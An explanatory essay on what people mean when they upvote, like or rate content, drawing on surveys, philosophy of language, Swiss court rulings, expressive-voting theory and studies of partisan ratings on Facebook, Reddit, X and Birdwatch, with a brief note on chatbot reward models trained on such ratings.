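# What people express when they upvote, like or rate content

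## What a vote, like or rating records

One-click feedback is any vote, like, reaction, thumb or star rating that a person gives to content with a single action. Most large websites and apps collect it. Readers of the discussion site Reddit vote posts up or down, viewers of short videos tap a heart, shoppers rate products with stars, and chatbot users can give an answer a thumbs up or down. Software turns these responses into a score, and people tend to read a high score as a sign that the content is good.

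People can upvote, like or rate something to judge its quality, but they can also do it to greet someone, show loyalty or move the score, out of habit, or in response to the votes already there. Reddit has had upvotes since it opened in 2005, but in 2026 Lu, writing in the *Journal of Pragmatics*, still found little empirical evidence of how and why people use them.

### The main forms

Votes, likes and ratings differ most obviously in how much a person can express with them. *Recommendation systems* (2011), a survey of software that suggests products and content, sorts the data into ratings, binary data and unary data. Ratings place an item on a scale, which might run from 1 to 6 or from dislike through indifferent to like. Binary data come from a choice between two responses, such as an upvote and a downvote or a chatbot's two thumbs. Unary data come from a single possible response, such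 as a like button that has no opposite. Facebook's reactions ("Haha", "Sad", "Angry") offer different kinds of response rather than the degrees offered by star ratings. Android Authority contrasts these reactions with Reddit's two arrows, which offer no option between up and down.

Combining votes into a single score discards some information about how people voted. Reddit subtracts downvotes from upvotes. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which scores 8. A post with 8 upvotes and no downvotes would get the same score.

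When a site offers few reactions, people also have to use the same button for different complaints. In June 2026 YouTube retired the dislike button on Shorts, its short-video feed, and replaced the thumbs-up with a heart. YouTube said a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea". Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube updates reaction options for Shorts* that a viewer who dislikes a Short now has to open a menu and choose "Not Interested", "Don't recommend this channel" or a report, and that creators receive no new dislike data. The menu separates complaints about one video from complaints about a whole channel, but it still has no option for poor audio.

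Some sites publish an official meaning for their votes, and the meanings conflict. Stack Internal, the version of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow that companies use internally, tells people to upvote posts that show research effort and are useful and clear. Codidact, a network of community question-and-answer sites, explains in *Voting* that voting is in a sense a way to ask for more or less of that kind of content. A careful answer on a subject that the site already covers too often would earn an upvote under Stack Internal's rule and perhaps a downvote under Codidact's. A vote on either site doesn't show which rule the voter had in mind, or whether the voter had read any rule.

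Who can see the vote also matters. According to Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024), anyone could look up a person's likes on X, formerly Twitter, until June 2024, when the company hid them from everyone except that person and the post's author. Reddit shows other users the vote total but not who voted. A thumbs up or down on a chatbot's answer goes to the company and isn't shown to other users.

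An individual vote and the running total can have different audiences. In November 2021 YouTube hid dislike counts from viewers but left them visible to each video's creator. In a test, the company had found that viewers were less likely to pile dislikes onto a video when they could not see the count, so at least some earlier dislikes must have been meant to raise it. Other viewers told YouTube that they had used the count to decide whether to watch.

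Voting, liking or rating usually takes about a second and is free. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey of Reddit users, the average likelihood of upvoting a comment was 5.47, against 3.87 for posting the same comment from one's main account, on a scale where the researchers counted anything above 4 as willingness. Participants said they would upvote 65.8% of the views they agreed with but would not post. These are people's predictions of their own behaviour, but they suggest that an easy button draws in opinions that people would otherwise not express. Some drawbacks are less visible. Stack Internal limits how many votes a user can cast each day, and when someone gives a thumbs up or down to an answer from the chatbot Claude, its developer Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it for training.

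### Explicit and implicit feedback

Engineers who build recommendation software divide the feedback they collect into explicit and implicit. Explicit feedback is a response to a request for evaluation, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as evaluation although nobody asked for one, such as watching a video to the end, copying a chatbot's answer or continuing the chat. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the usual account of the trade-off. Explicit feedback is clear but scarce, because most people do not bother to rate things. Implicit feedback is plentiful but noisy, because a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who did nothing may never have seen the item. *Recommendation systems* adds that the numbers in implicit data measure confidence, whereas explicit ratings measure preference. For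 example, playing a song forty times is good evidence that someone likes it, but does not show that they like it forty times as much as a song they played once.

Likes fit badly into this scheme. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* counts likes and thumbs as explicit. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count likes as implicit, and divide implicit feedback by what the user intended. A like is intentional feedback if the user means it to inform the algorithm, and unintentional if they like the post out of appreciation. The researchers interviewed 34 users of apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Only two mentioned liking posts to steer their feed, while 21 mentioned using a "Not interested" button and 20 mentioned deliberately ignoring posts or swiping past them. These figures count who brought up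 a behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone does it.

*Personalized Search* (2015) is stricter and counts feedback as explicit only if the user knows that the system treats it as a judgement of relevance. If two people press the same button under the same post and only one of them knows this, only that person gives explicit feedback.

The user chooses to press the like button, but the platform determines what the press means. On the Russian social network VKontakte, reposting a post automatically likes it (*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, 2026), so some likes come from people who never pressed the like button. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the signals that help the company predict whether a user will like a post, including the likes the user gave to posts on the same topic in the last 30 days and to the same author in the past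 three months. A single like can therefore count as evidence of interest in both the topic and the author, whichever the user had in mind.

Platforms also decide how much a like counts in ranking. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described a ranking formula in the code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted like counted half as much as a predicted retweet and a predicted reply counted the same as 27 predicted retweets. Few users could have known these weights when they liked a post. But when X hid likes in 2024, it told users that liking more posts would improve their own feeds, which gave them a reason other than praise to press the button.

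### From a post to a recorded click

*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* sets out two conditions for liking a post: the person must know about the post and must decide to like it. Each condition covers several steps. The platform shows the post, and the person notices it, perhaps reads it, forms some opinion and decides whether to press anything.

People may not vote on an item for reasons unrelated to the item itself, such as its position in a feed. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment that moved posts up and down a Reddit feed and recorded which ones participants selected. Placing the same post in the lower half of the feed cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Selecting a post is not the same as liking it, but someone who scrolls past a post doesn't vote on it.

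A little arithmetic shows how much the early steps can matter. Leaving aside differences between people, the expected number of likes is

likes = people shown the post × share who notice it × share of those who press.

Suppose a platform shows one post to 10,000 people, half notice it, and 2% of those who notice it press like. The post gets 100 likes. The platform shows another post to 2,000 people, half notice it, and 6% of those who notice it press like. The second post gets only 60 likes, even though people who noticed it were three times as likely to press like.

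People can vote on content after seeing only the headline. Their votes may also reflect something other than quality, such as agreement. Participants in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* said they would upvote 83.0% of the views they shared and 65.4% of the views they did not. Agreement therefore plays a part, but the gap is modest, and people who used upvotes only to mean "I agree" would not upvote two thirds of the views they don't share. Even someone with a firm opinion may leave no feedback, because propensity, the probability that a given person leaves feedback on a given item, varies between people and between items.

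Suppose Maria posts instructions for fixing a leaking tap and ends with a complaint about landlords who never send a plumber. Five people like the post. Ana follows the instructions, stops her leak and thinks the explanation is good. Ben, Maria's cousin, hasn't opened the post, but he likes everything she posts as a way of saying hello. Chloe rents her flat, so she skips the instructions and enjoys the complaint about landlords. Dev has no leak but wants his feed to show more repairs and less football. Emil sees four likes and adds a fifth without much thought.

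The post has five likes. If the instructions had been wrong, only Ana would clearly have had a reason to withhold her like. Ben would have withheld his if a stranger had written the post, and Chloe would have withheld hers without the landlords. Emil might have withheld his if the count had been hidden. The total is the same whatever the reasons, so researchers who want to separate the motives have to make similar changes, one at a time, and see which votes disappear.

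### What a click can reveal about preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. A considered preference is what the person would prefer after adequate information and reflection, and nobody can observe it directly. Economists developed the idea of revealed preference for purchases, where buying one thing means giving up money that could have bought another. A person gives up almost nothing to like a post, so a like is weaker evidence of what they value. An observer also has to guess what the person was choosing. Chloe's like might show that she likes plumbing advice, complaints about landlords or Maria.

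What people say they would do can also differ from what they do. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, studied both using X's 2024 decision to hide likers' identities. If fear of being seen had been holding people back, likes should have risen on posts that are awkward to endorse in public. The researchers compared posts by politicians, political influencers, extremists and OnlyFans performers with posts by actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. Across 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, they detected no relative rise. In a separate survey of 203 X users, some participants, especially those with more education and income, said they would be somewhat more willing to like such posts in private, but the average willingness of the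 whole group barely changed.

Chuai and colleagues plausibly suggest a gap between intention and behaviour, but the 203 respondents are not the people who gave the 324 million likes in the other data, so the comparison cannot show that anyone failed to act on a stated wish. People could also still see who had liked their posts, so some of the embarrassment remained.

A click reveals a considered judgement of quality only if the person examined the item, judged it on its quality, and reported that judgement sincerely. Ben didn't examine the post. Chloe read only the part she enjoyed, and judged it on something other than whether the repair works. Dev may have examined the post closely, but his like is a request to the software. Someone who recognises a rival's answer as excellent but votes it down to keep their own on top meets the first two conditions but reports insincerely. Ana comes closest.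 She examined the post honestly, but she lacked a fact that mattered, and she might not stand by her like if a plumber told her that the repair would fail within a month.

Platforms use the counts to choose and order what people see. X, for instance, predicts each post's engagement (recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time) and ranks posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. AI developers use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to compare versions of a chatbot and to train new ones, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT.

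Training from human approval often involves a reward model, which is trained to predict that approval. Another model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model that wrote them to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the examples of approval are likes, the reward model learns to predict likes, including Ben's and Emil's.

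## What users say a like means

Most of the researchers who have asked people why they press like studied Facebook, which introduced its like button in 2009. In *Please Like This Paper*, the philosopher Lucy McDonald (2021) quotes the product manager who announced the button: "When your friends share something great, let them know you like it." Users have since described many other reasons for pressing it.

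### How researchers asked

*The social significance of the Facebook Like button* (Eranti and Lonkila, 2015) reports a 2013 classroom survey of 26 Finnish university students about their motives for liking. The students used likes to praise posts, but also to pursue dates, regulate conversations and keep up friendships. They also considered who might see a like and the likes a post already had.

For *One Click, Many Meanings*, Hayes, Carr and Wohn (2016) asked 25 people in focus groups and 26 in interviews about likes, favourites and other one-click responses. They sorted the uses into faithful ones, which match what the designers intended, and ironic ones, which don't. These terms come from the theory they drew on, and "ironic" here covers much more than sarcasm. Someone who likes everything a cousin posts as a way of saying hello would be an ironic user, even though they mean it kindly.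 The researchers concluded that a click may reflect the relationship between two people as much as the content.

Samples this small can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. Someone who has pressed the button thousands of times may also answer general questions about liking by recalling mainly the unusual cases. Levordashka, Utz and Ambros (2016) criticised earlier research for this in *What's in a Like?* and tried to avoid the problem by having people look at posts they had recently liked on Facebook and give their motives for each one. The researchers could then relate the motives to the post's content, how the liker and the poster knew each other, and the liker's personality.

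In *A Functional Approach to the Facebook Like Button*, Sumner, Ruge-Jones and Alcorn (2018) asked people about their general reasons for liking posts and about their most recent likes. They separated content-based meanings ("this is funny") from relationship-based ones ("I'm thinking of you"). They also asked what people hoped to accomplish, such as helping a relationship along or presenting themselves in a certain way. Content-based meanings were the main ones, according to a summary in *What Does a "Like" on Social Media Mean?* (Arif, Ragsdale and Ittefaq, 2024). This gives some support for reading likes as reactions to posts, but the content-based category is broad enough to include likes for jokes and opinions as well as for good instructions.

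How common a motive is also depends on whether you count people or likes. Suppose nine people each like one post a day because they enjoy it, and a tenth likes 41 posts a day to be friendly. Nine in ten people report enjoyment, but 41 of the day's 50 likes, or 82%, are friendly. Asking all ten about their most recent like wouldn't help, because the tenth person would still give only one of the ten answers. A score adds up likes, so the 82% is the relevant figure for interpreting a score, and a survey that weights respondents equally will miss it.

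### The motives people report

Enjoyment is a recurring motive for clicking like. Lee, Hansen and Lee (2016), in *What makes us click "like" on Facebook?*, found that enjoyment and personal relationships were the most salient motives. People with higher self-esteem, more emotional stability and less concern for what others expected of them tended to click like to express enjoyment. *Facebook users' motivation for clicking the "Like" button* reports on five motives among 743 university students: pleasure, usefulness, compliance, conformity and affiliation. Each was associated with a more favourable attitude to clicking like. This result doesn't show how often each motive leads to a like, because a motive can improve someone's attitude to liking without accounting for many of their likes.

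Agreement is hard to separate from enjoyment, and it isn't always clear what someone who likes a post agrees with. McDonald gives the example of a friend who quotes an offensive remark by a politician. People might like the post because they share the politician's view, or because they detest the remark and are glad the friend drew attention to it.

Participants in the study by Sumner and colleagues also named buttons they wished Facebook offered, including Agree, Disagree, Sympathy, Congratulations, Interesting, Funny and Got It. The list is indirect evidence of what people were using the like button for, or at least of what they wanted to express with one click and couldn't. Facebook's reactions, whose final design Wisniewski and colleagues (2020) date to February 2016, cover a few of these wishes, such as Funny. None means "Got It", so someone who only wants to confirm that a message has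 arrived still has to like it or write something.

A like that acknowledges a post can also express support, especially when the news is bad. *How Affective Is a "like"?* (2016) describes a national survey of 323 US adults, who experienced likes, favourites and upvotes as supportive even though the buttons carry no fixed meaning. Carr, Wohn and Hayes (2016) found in *As social support* that people interpret the same click differently depending on the sender and the situation. A like from an old friend the day after a funeral may mean much more to the recipient than a stranger's like under the same post.

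People also use likes to manage relationships. Arif and colleagues interviewed Instagram users in the United States, who described liking images to start, strengthen or maintain a connection, to return earlier likes, and to encourage more contact offline. They often withheld likes for personal reasons too, such as bad feelings towards the other person, a lack of interest in connecting or a wish to redefine the relationship. Someone may therefore withhold a like even if they think the photo is very good.

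Returning a favour seems to matter most between people who aren't close. Stsiampkouskaya and colleagues (2021), whose work Arif and colleagues review, found that acquaintances tend to trade likes, whereas close friends like each other's posts whether or not they have had likes in return. Liking can also become a duty. The same review describes a study of the Chinese app WeChat by Xu and colleagues (2020), in which people felt more morally obliged to like a friend's post when they felt close to the friend, when they perceived the friend as having authority and when their peers set the example. Those who felt more obliged were more inclined to press the button. None of these three influences has anything to do with how good the post is. (Buyers and sellers who rate each other have money at stake as well.)

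Ozanne and colleagues (2017) interviewed daily Facebook users in the United States and Ecuador for *An Investigation Into Facebook "Liking" Behavior*. They found four categories of motives: entertainment, finding information, bonding, and identifying oneself with something. The last category includes most likes given to show loyalty to a group or improve one's public image. Users in the two countries had distinctly different preferences among the four categories.

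Some people use likes as bookmarks rather than messages. Users of X can look back through the posts they have liked, so liking a recipe is a reasonable way to find it again. Someone who does this may like a post they haven't had time to read, in which case the like reflects interest in the subject, or perhaps only in the headline.

Sarcasm is the hardest motive to detect. A person might like a rival's boast to mock it, but the rival has to know enough about that person to recognize the sarcasm. Software that counts likes doesn't have this information unless someone supplies it.

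### What act a like performs

McDonald asks whether a like is a single kind of act, whatever the motive behind it. Philosophers of language study acts of this kind, such as promising. Someone may make a promise out of love or out of guilt, and it is a promise either way.

She first considers the idea that a like asserts "I like this". That would explain why people enjoy receiving likes and why likes are ambiguous, since "this" may refer to the content of a post or to the fact that someone posted it. But people don't argue about whether a like is true, as they do with a post. They also don't usually treat a like as a contribution to the discussion in its own right, as they would a comment.

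Likes on sad news are hard to explain if a like expresses a feeling, as "Yay!" does. An Instagram post announcing the death of the actor Chadwick Boseman in August 2020 had over 19 million likes by the following March. Probably few of those people felt happy about the death or wanted anyone to think they did.

McDonald looks for a stable function in likes rather than a stable content. She argues that liking is a phatic act, one whose purpose is to build or maintain a social bond. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski introduced the idea to describe talk such as "How are you?" and "Fine, thanks", in which the exchange matters more than the information. On McDonald's account, a like shows the author that someone has received the post, much as "mhmm" reassures a speaker that the other person is listening. It also supports what politeness researchers call the author's positive face, roughly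 the good image that people have of themselves and want others to share. People can show attention or be polite without doing both, as when they stare intensely or give a compliment that doesn't respond to anything the other person said. A nod or a smile usually does both, and McDonald thinks a like is the online equivalent.

Comparing a like to a nod fits the likes on sad posts well, because people also nod when a friend tells them bad news. Likes can be insincere, but this doesn't show that they must express something, since a smile can be insincere in the same way. The comparison is also compatible with the finding that content-based meanings are the main ones, since a nod can mean "I agree" when the context makes that clear.

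It fits Ben better than it fits Dev, who liked Maria's post to see more repairs in his feed and would have done so even if she could never find out. McDonald could reply that Dev is using a social gesture for a private purpose, like someone who waves to test a sore shoulder. That reply works if likes such as Dev's are unusual. They may be, since hardly anyone Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned them. But likes used as bookmarks would also have to be unusual.

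McDonald limits her analysis mainly to likes that individuals give to text posts on Facebook. Extending it to Reddit requires care because votes there are anonymous, so an upvote cannot be a greeting from anyone in particular. The author can still take an upvote as a sign that somebody was listening, which may be why the American adults in the 2016 survey found upvotes supportive too.

If likes aren't endorsements, a large number of them doesn't measure how highly people think of the author. McDonald points out that some people get many likes from people who hold them in low regard. People can also buy likes, but not someone's good opinion. She suggests that the total measures a form of social capital, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the resources a person gains from a network of relationships. On this view, comparing the totals of two posts may amount to comparing how well connected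 their authors are.

### Whether a like is an endorsement in law

Courts have had to decide what a like means because people have been prosecuted for liking posts. In May 2017 the Zurich district court convicted a man of defamation. He had called the head of an association a racist and a fascist on Facebook, and had also liked other people's posts accusing the head or the association of antisemitism. His lawyer argued that a like merely links to a post and does less than a retweet.

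Bezirksgericht Zürich (2017), the court's written judgment, treats each like as agreement and as a way of spreading the post. The judge reasoned that the thumbs-up symbol clearly signals agreement, and that a user who rejected a post would have to write a comment or at least ignore it. The like also spread the accusation, since other members of the Facebook groups could see it and, depending on their settings, might be notified. But one liked post linked to an article about the head's earlier conviction for breaking Switzerland's law against racism, which the association mentioned on its own website, so the judge found that liking that post was no offence. The judgment was not yet final because it had been appealed.

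The argument about the thumbs-up overlooks people who like a post without agreeing or disagreeing with it. They may like it to show that they have seen it, or because a friend wrote it. McDonald objects to the ruling for this reason. She accepts that a like on Facebook can spread a post, but says courts should also consider how many people could see it and whether the user pressed the button by accident.

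The judge may nevertheless have been right about this defendant. The defendant told investigators that people express agreement when they like a post, and he said in court that he had given the likes deliberately because he stood behind the statements. His own account is much better evidence of what he meant than the clicks alone, and someone who reads a score rarely has such an account.

In January 2020 Switzerland's highest court took a different view in another Zurich case, finding the meaning of a like too vague to count as an endorsement in general (Ronzani, 2020, *Federal Court Does Not «Like» Facebook*). A like might show that the user enjoys the content, applauds it or has a relationship with the author, and the judges mentioned parents who like everything their children post. Unless the user adds a comment, a like normally only spreads the post. According to LawInside's *Un like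 peut-il être pénal ?*, for a like to be defamation, the post must therefore become visible to a third person, who must notice it because of the like.

Ronzani's reservation is that a thumbs up and a thumbs down can't have the same empty meaning on a service that offers both, or nobody would need to choose between them. The same applies to Reddit, where someone who upvotes could have downvoted or done nothing. An upvote is therefore favourable in some way, but it doesn't show whether the voter favours the argument, the conclusion or the joke.

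### How far to trust the answers

In *Assessing the Cognitive and Communicative Properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes*, Sumner, Hayes and colleagues (2020) surveyed 255 people aged 18 to 24. Respondents considered the like and every reaction except Angry more literal than not, with Like and Love closest to their literal meanings. This is consistent with the interviews, since a person may think that a like usually means "I like this" and still use it to greet a cousin. But interviewers who look for many meanings will probably find them, and may leave the impression that the literal one is rare. The survey is a reason not to assume that most likes have a hidden meaning.

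The same young adults described likes as more automatic and less deliberate than reactions, which makes what people say about their likes less reliable. Someone who liked a post without thinking may not have had a reason. If a researcher asks for one, "I thought it was funny" is an easy answer, and the person may well believe it. Showing people the posts they liked, as Levordashka and colleagues did, helps them remember the posts but can't help them recall a reason if they never had one.

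Habit is a plausible cause of such clicks. Anderson and Wood (2023) include liking among the actions that social media sites make easy and so encourage people to repeat. Their best evidence for habit concerns posting, not liking. Anderson and Wood (2021) found that a 2008 change to Facebook's design hindered posting only among frequent, habitual users. This suggests habit because a new layout removes the familiar cues that habitual users act on, while people who think before posting should cope with it. Liking takes less effort than posting, so habit could easily play a larger part in it, but a similar test on likes would be better evidence than this inference.

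Researchers can sometimes check what people say against what they do. Some users told Chuai and colleagues that they would like risky posts more readily in private, but likes on such posts did not detectably rise when X hid likers' identities. The researchers also compared likes with reposts, which stayed public, on the same politically or sexually sensitive accounts. If embarrassment had been holding people back, likes should have risen relative to reposts, but the researchers detected no such rise.

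The samples also limit what anyone can conclude. Many consist of students and young adults, who may use likes differently from older people. Some of the best-known answers also predate Facebook's Sad button. Eranti and Lonkila collected theirs in 2013, and Hayes and colleagues in October 2014. A like on a post about a bereavement may mean something different now that users can choose other reactions.

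Arif and colleagues note that most research on likes has concerned Facebook, where people largely know the people whose posts they see. Relationship motives should be weaker on platforms where most authors are strangers. Newer studies cover other platforms but often address narrower topics, such as steering a feed on Douyin or liking risky posts on X. Lu's 2026 complaint about the lack of evidence still applies to Reddit, where votes look most like judgements of quality, and Facebook users' answers are a poor substitute for evidence from Reddit users.

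## Votes as displays of group identity

People sometimes like a post to show which side they are on. Ozanne and colleagues interviewed Facebook users, who said that one reason they liked posts was to identify themselves with something. A supporter of a football club or a political party can do this with a single click. Such a vote is expressive, meaning that people cast it to show something about themselves or to tell someone else something, whatever its effect on the score. The idea comes from research on elections, where people vote even though a single ballot almost never changes the result.

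### The theory of expressive voting

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed the best-known version of the theory. Brennan and Lomasky (1994) argue in *Democracy and Decision* that fully rational voters will not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer. Someone choosing between candidates A and B can consider which one they want to win and which one they would enjoy supporting. The first consideration matters only if their vote decides the election. In simplified form, they should vote for A if

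p × (value of A winning − value of B winning) + (satisfaction of voting for A − satisfaction of voting for B) > 0,

where p is the chance that one vote decides the result.

Suppose a voter would gain $5,000 more from a win for B than from a win for A, but voting for A gives the voter satisfaction worth one cent more. If p, the probability that one vote decides the outcome, is one in ten million, the expected gain from voting for B is only a twentieth of a cent, so the voter rationally chooses A. If most voters are in the same position, A wins and each of them is worse off by nearly $5,000.

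Hamlin and Jennings (2009), who review the theory in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, describe this as a trade-off. Expressing yourself can mean giving up the option with the best outcome, but you lose little by doing so when your choice has little effect, whatever the reason. Letters to a local newspaper aren't counted like votes, but someone who writes one about a problem may still just be venting, and may write even if they know that the letter will change nothing.

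Economists have compared expressive voting to cheering at a match and to talking at a dinner party. Hamlin and Jennings point out that cheering may explain why people vote at all, but not why they would switch sides, since a Manchester United fan doesn't cheer for the other team just because one voice makes no difference. A dinner guest, however, may speak up for policies they would never introduce if they had the power. Results are harder to interpret if voters behave like the guest, because expression then changes which option they support.

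Group loyalty can distort online scores even if people never like a post they consider bad. Suppose two posts are equally good, but one supports a political party and the other explains how to prune roses. If party supporters press like partly for the pleasure of cheering for their party, the political post gets more likes.

Expressive voters can also show opposition. Hamlin and Jennings report Brennan's argument that someone may vote for B mainly for the satisfaction of opposing C. On Reddit, this person could simply downvote C. In a passage that DBx (2019) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day*, Brennan and Lomasky thought that votes with little consequence for the voter would encourage extreme expression, both altruistic and malicious, and that secrecy might favour the malicious kind. If they were right, anonymous downvotes should be more malicious than public ones, but they were writing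 about elections and this is only a prediction.

Hamlin and Jennings argue that people can express themselves even in a secret ballot. In their view, expression needs some possible audience, but that audience can be just the voter, much as people who give to charity may enjoy the "warm glow" of having given. Voters may also vote for a party so that they can speak up for it later without being hypocrites.

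The evidence for the theory of expressive voting is mixed. Of nine papers that Tyran and Wagner examined in 2016, two supported it, three gave it weak support and four gave it none. Tyran and Wagner thought limitations of the experimental methods might explain the disagreement.

### Where online votes differ from ballots

An upvote on a Reddit post that already has 10,000 of them fits the theory well because it changes almost nothing. In a small thread, a vote is much more likely to affect the outcome, since a single downvote takes a comment's score from 1 to 0. But most voters gain little from a comment's position, so expression can still outweigh the outcome even when a vote is almost certain to affect it. Voters have more at stake when the comment is their own or a rival's.

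Unlike a ballot, a like can also change what the voter sees next. When Dev likes Maria's repair instructions, the software may show him more repairs, however many other people have liked the post. A party supporter who likes every post by their party to show loyalty may fill their own feed with party posts, even if they would rather see something else. They may not realize that their likes are the cause.

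Votes on Reddit are anonymous, so users who want to show others their loyalty to a group have to write a comment. A Facebook like is much better suited to this because friends can see it.

Voters in an election usually choose once, from a short list. Social media users see far more posts than they vote on, so group loyalty can affect which posts they vote on as well as how they vote.

As a writer for Econlib argues, if people vote expressively, we can learn little from the result about which outcomes they want. Likes from loyal supporters may also be a poor guide to whether content is good, which is what many people who read a score want to know. But expressive votes can still reflect real preferences. Hamlin and Jennings decline to call either expressive or outcome-oriented preferences the true ones, and suggest that a choice that gives both their proper weight may come closest to a fully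 considered preference. A tenant who likes another tenant's complaint without thinking about whether it is fair may really value solidarity.

### Showing loyalty and sincerely preferring one's own side

People who favour posts from their own side may want their group to see them do it, or they may sincerely think those posts are better. Researchers and commentators often merge these two explanations because both predict the same votes.

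Chloe liked Maria's post for its complaint about landlords. She may have wanted other tenants to see that she was on their side. Or she may have thought the complaint was perceptive, even though she would have found the same complaint about tenants petty. In that case she is biased, but she is still using the like to express what she thinks of the post.

Hiding the names of the people who liked the post would help distinguish sincere likes from those meant for an audience. Chloe would have less reason to press like if she wanted to be seen, but just as much if she sincerely admired the complaint. Hiding the identity of Maria, the post's author, would be less informative. Tenants who don't know whose side she is on can't favour that side, sincerely or for show, so both kinds of partisan vote might disappear.

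However, Chloe may enjoy supporting tenants even in private, and keep pressing like after her name is hidden, although she would admit on reflection that the complaint was unfair. To detect this, researchers could pay people for judging posts accurately, for example by how well their ratings match those of a neutral panel. This would give people who had been voting to support their side a reason to stop, while people who were biased but honest would still judge the posts wrongly. Researchers could also ask people for a careful private assessment and compare it with their votes.

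### Partisan engagement and partisan ratings

Many studies of partisanship online measure engagement without knowing who engaged. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden examined 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by US news organisations and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the poster's own political side or the opposing one, such as politicians' names, and compared posts after adjusting for factors such as account size and whether the post had a picture.

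Each additional word about the opposing side in a post was associated with 67% higher odds of a share or retweet. The increase was 99% for posts by members of Congress and 41% for posts by news organisations. Words about the author's own side had no statistically significant effect overall. Words about opponents were also associated with more "angry" reactions, and words about the author's own side with more "love" reactions, but the link with anger was about twice as strong.

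This is roughly what one would expect if people share posts to identify themselves with a party, since attacking the opposition is an easy way to show which side you are on. It would also fit if people sincerely find such posts important. The main result concerns sharing, which is a better display than most likes because it shows the post to more people. A high count may therefore reflect how useful a post is for taking sides more than how many people think it is good.

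The angry reactions are ambiguous too. When a Democratic senator attacks Republicans, Democrats may press "angry" because they agree with the senator, and Republicans because they disagree. Rathje and colleagues could not see who had reacted, so they could not count the two groups separately. They also could not tell how much the platforms' ranking had contributed, for instance by showing posts about opponents to more people. Members of Congress can see which of their posts do well and may learn to write more like them, but this learning wouldn't explain why people responded to the earlier posts.

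Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to get beyond such correlations in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, an analysis of 43,932 headlines. As the title indicates, negative wording and references to group identity each had a separate effect. However, the study measured news consumption, and people often read things they would never upvote.

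Ratings are more useful here when researchers know the politics of both the rater and the author. Allen, Martel and Rand had this information for Birdwatch, a Twitter programme in which volunteers wrote notes on misleading tweets and rated the notes of others. (It became Community Notes, whose algorithm looks for notes that people with different views agree are helpful.) According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), they found that volunteers rated notes as helpful at the following rates:

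| Raters | Notes by Democrats | Notes by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Democrats and Republicans each strongly preferred notes from their own side, by 40 and 61 percentage points respectively. If all the volunteers had rated the same notes on quality alone, both groups should have preferred the same side's notes. The gaps appeared even though Birdwatch asked a narrower question than a like button does.

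However, the volunteers chose which notes to rate. Democratic volunteers were also three times as likely to check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republican volunteers were 1.5 times as likely to check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. A Republican who rated a Democrat's note was therefore often rating criticism of a fellow Republican. The low rating might reflect the party of the note's author, the party of the person criticised, or a sincere belief that the tweet was true. It might also be an attempt to stop the note from gaining influence, which would make the vote strategic rather than expressive.

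People who look for an opponent's mistakes out of partisan loyalty may still find real ones. Allen, Martel and Rand asked professional fact-checkers to examine 57 tweets that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed on 86% of them. This is weaker support for the helpfulness ratings, because the fact-checkers judged the tweets and not the notes. Requiring only one fact-checker to agree was also a lenient standard.

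### Loyalty when nobody can see the vote

Reddit votes are anonymous, so they can be used to study group pressure where users have little opportunity for display. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* examines whether people keep quiet about opinions they think most of their community rejects, using 439 responses from 58 members of twelve political subreddits (Reddit communities). Participants chose between two opposing views on topics such as abortion and military spending, then said how likely they would be to post the view they had chosen, or to upvote it if someone else had posted it.

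Participants said they would probably upvote 83.0% of the views they agreed with when they thought most of the subreddit also agreed, and 65.4% when they thought most members were neutral or disagreed. The survey did not measure how often people upvote opinions they reject.

An opponent of abortion, for example, might expect to be in the minority on r/politics and in the majority on r/conservative. The survey suggests that this person would be less likely to upvote the same argument on r/politics. Showing off can't explain the difference, because nobody there would know how the person voted. The researchers suggest that people may fear isolation even when they are anonymous, or that an upvote also means "this belongs here", which people may be less willing to say about an unpopular view.

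Perceived popularity may be less closely related to upvoting than it appears from the percentages. On a seven-point scale, the average likelihood of upvoting was 5.63 for views that participants thought were popular and 4.93 for the others, a gap of 0.70. After the researchers adjusted for how strongly people agreed with each view, differences between participants and several other factors, the gap was only 0.22 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). They had not planned this analysis in advance.

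The corresponding gap for posting was larger, 1.14 points before adjustment and 0.76 after it. Other users can see who posts, so this fits the idea that an audience matters. But posting also takes more effort and invites hostile replies, so the difference between posting and upvoting doesn't isolate the effect of visibility.

### What happened when X hid likes

On 12 June 2024, X hid likers' names from other users. The like button stayed the same and likes still counted in the ranking of posts, so the change came closer to a clean test of whether visibility affects what people like. Chuai and colleagues detected no rise in likes on posts that are awkward to endorse in public, relative to other posts.

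Likes could have changed for reasons other than the hiding of names, such as the Biden–Trump debate two weeks later. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in likes for the risky accounts with the change for the safer accounts, which should have been less affected by hiding the names. Politicians held 562 of the 796 risky accounts, while most of the safer accounts belonged to entertainers.

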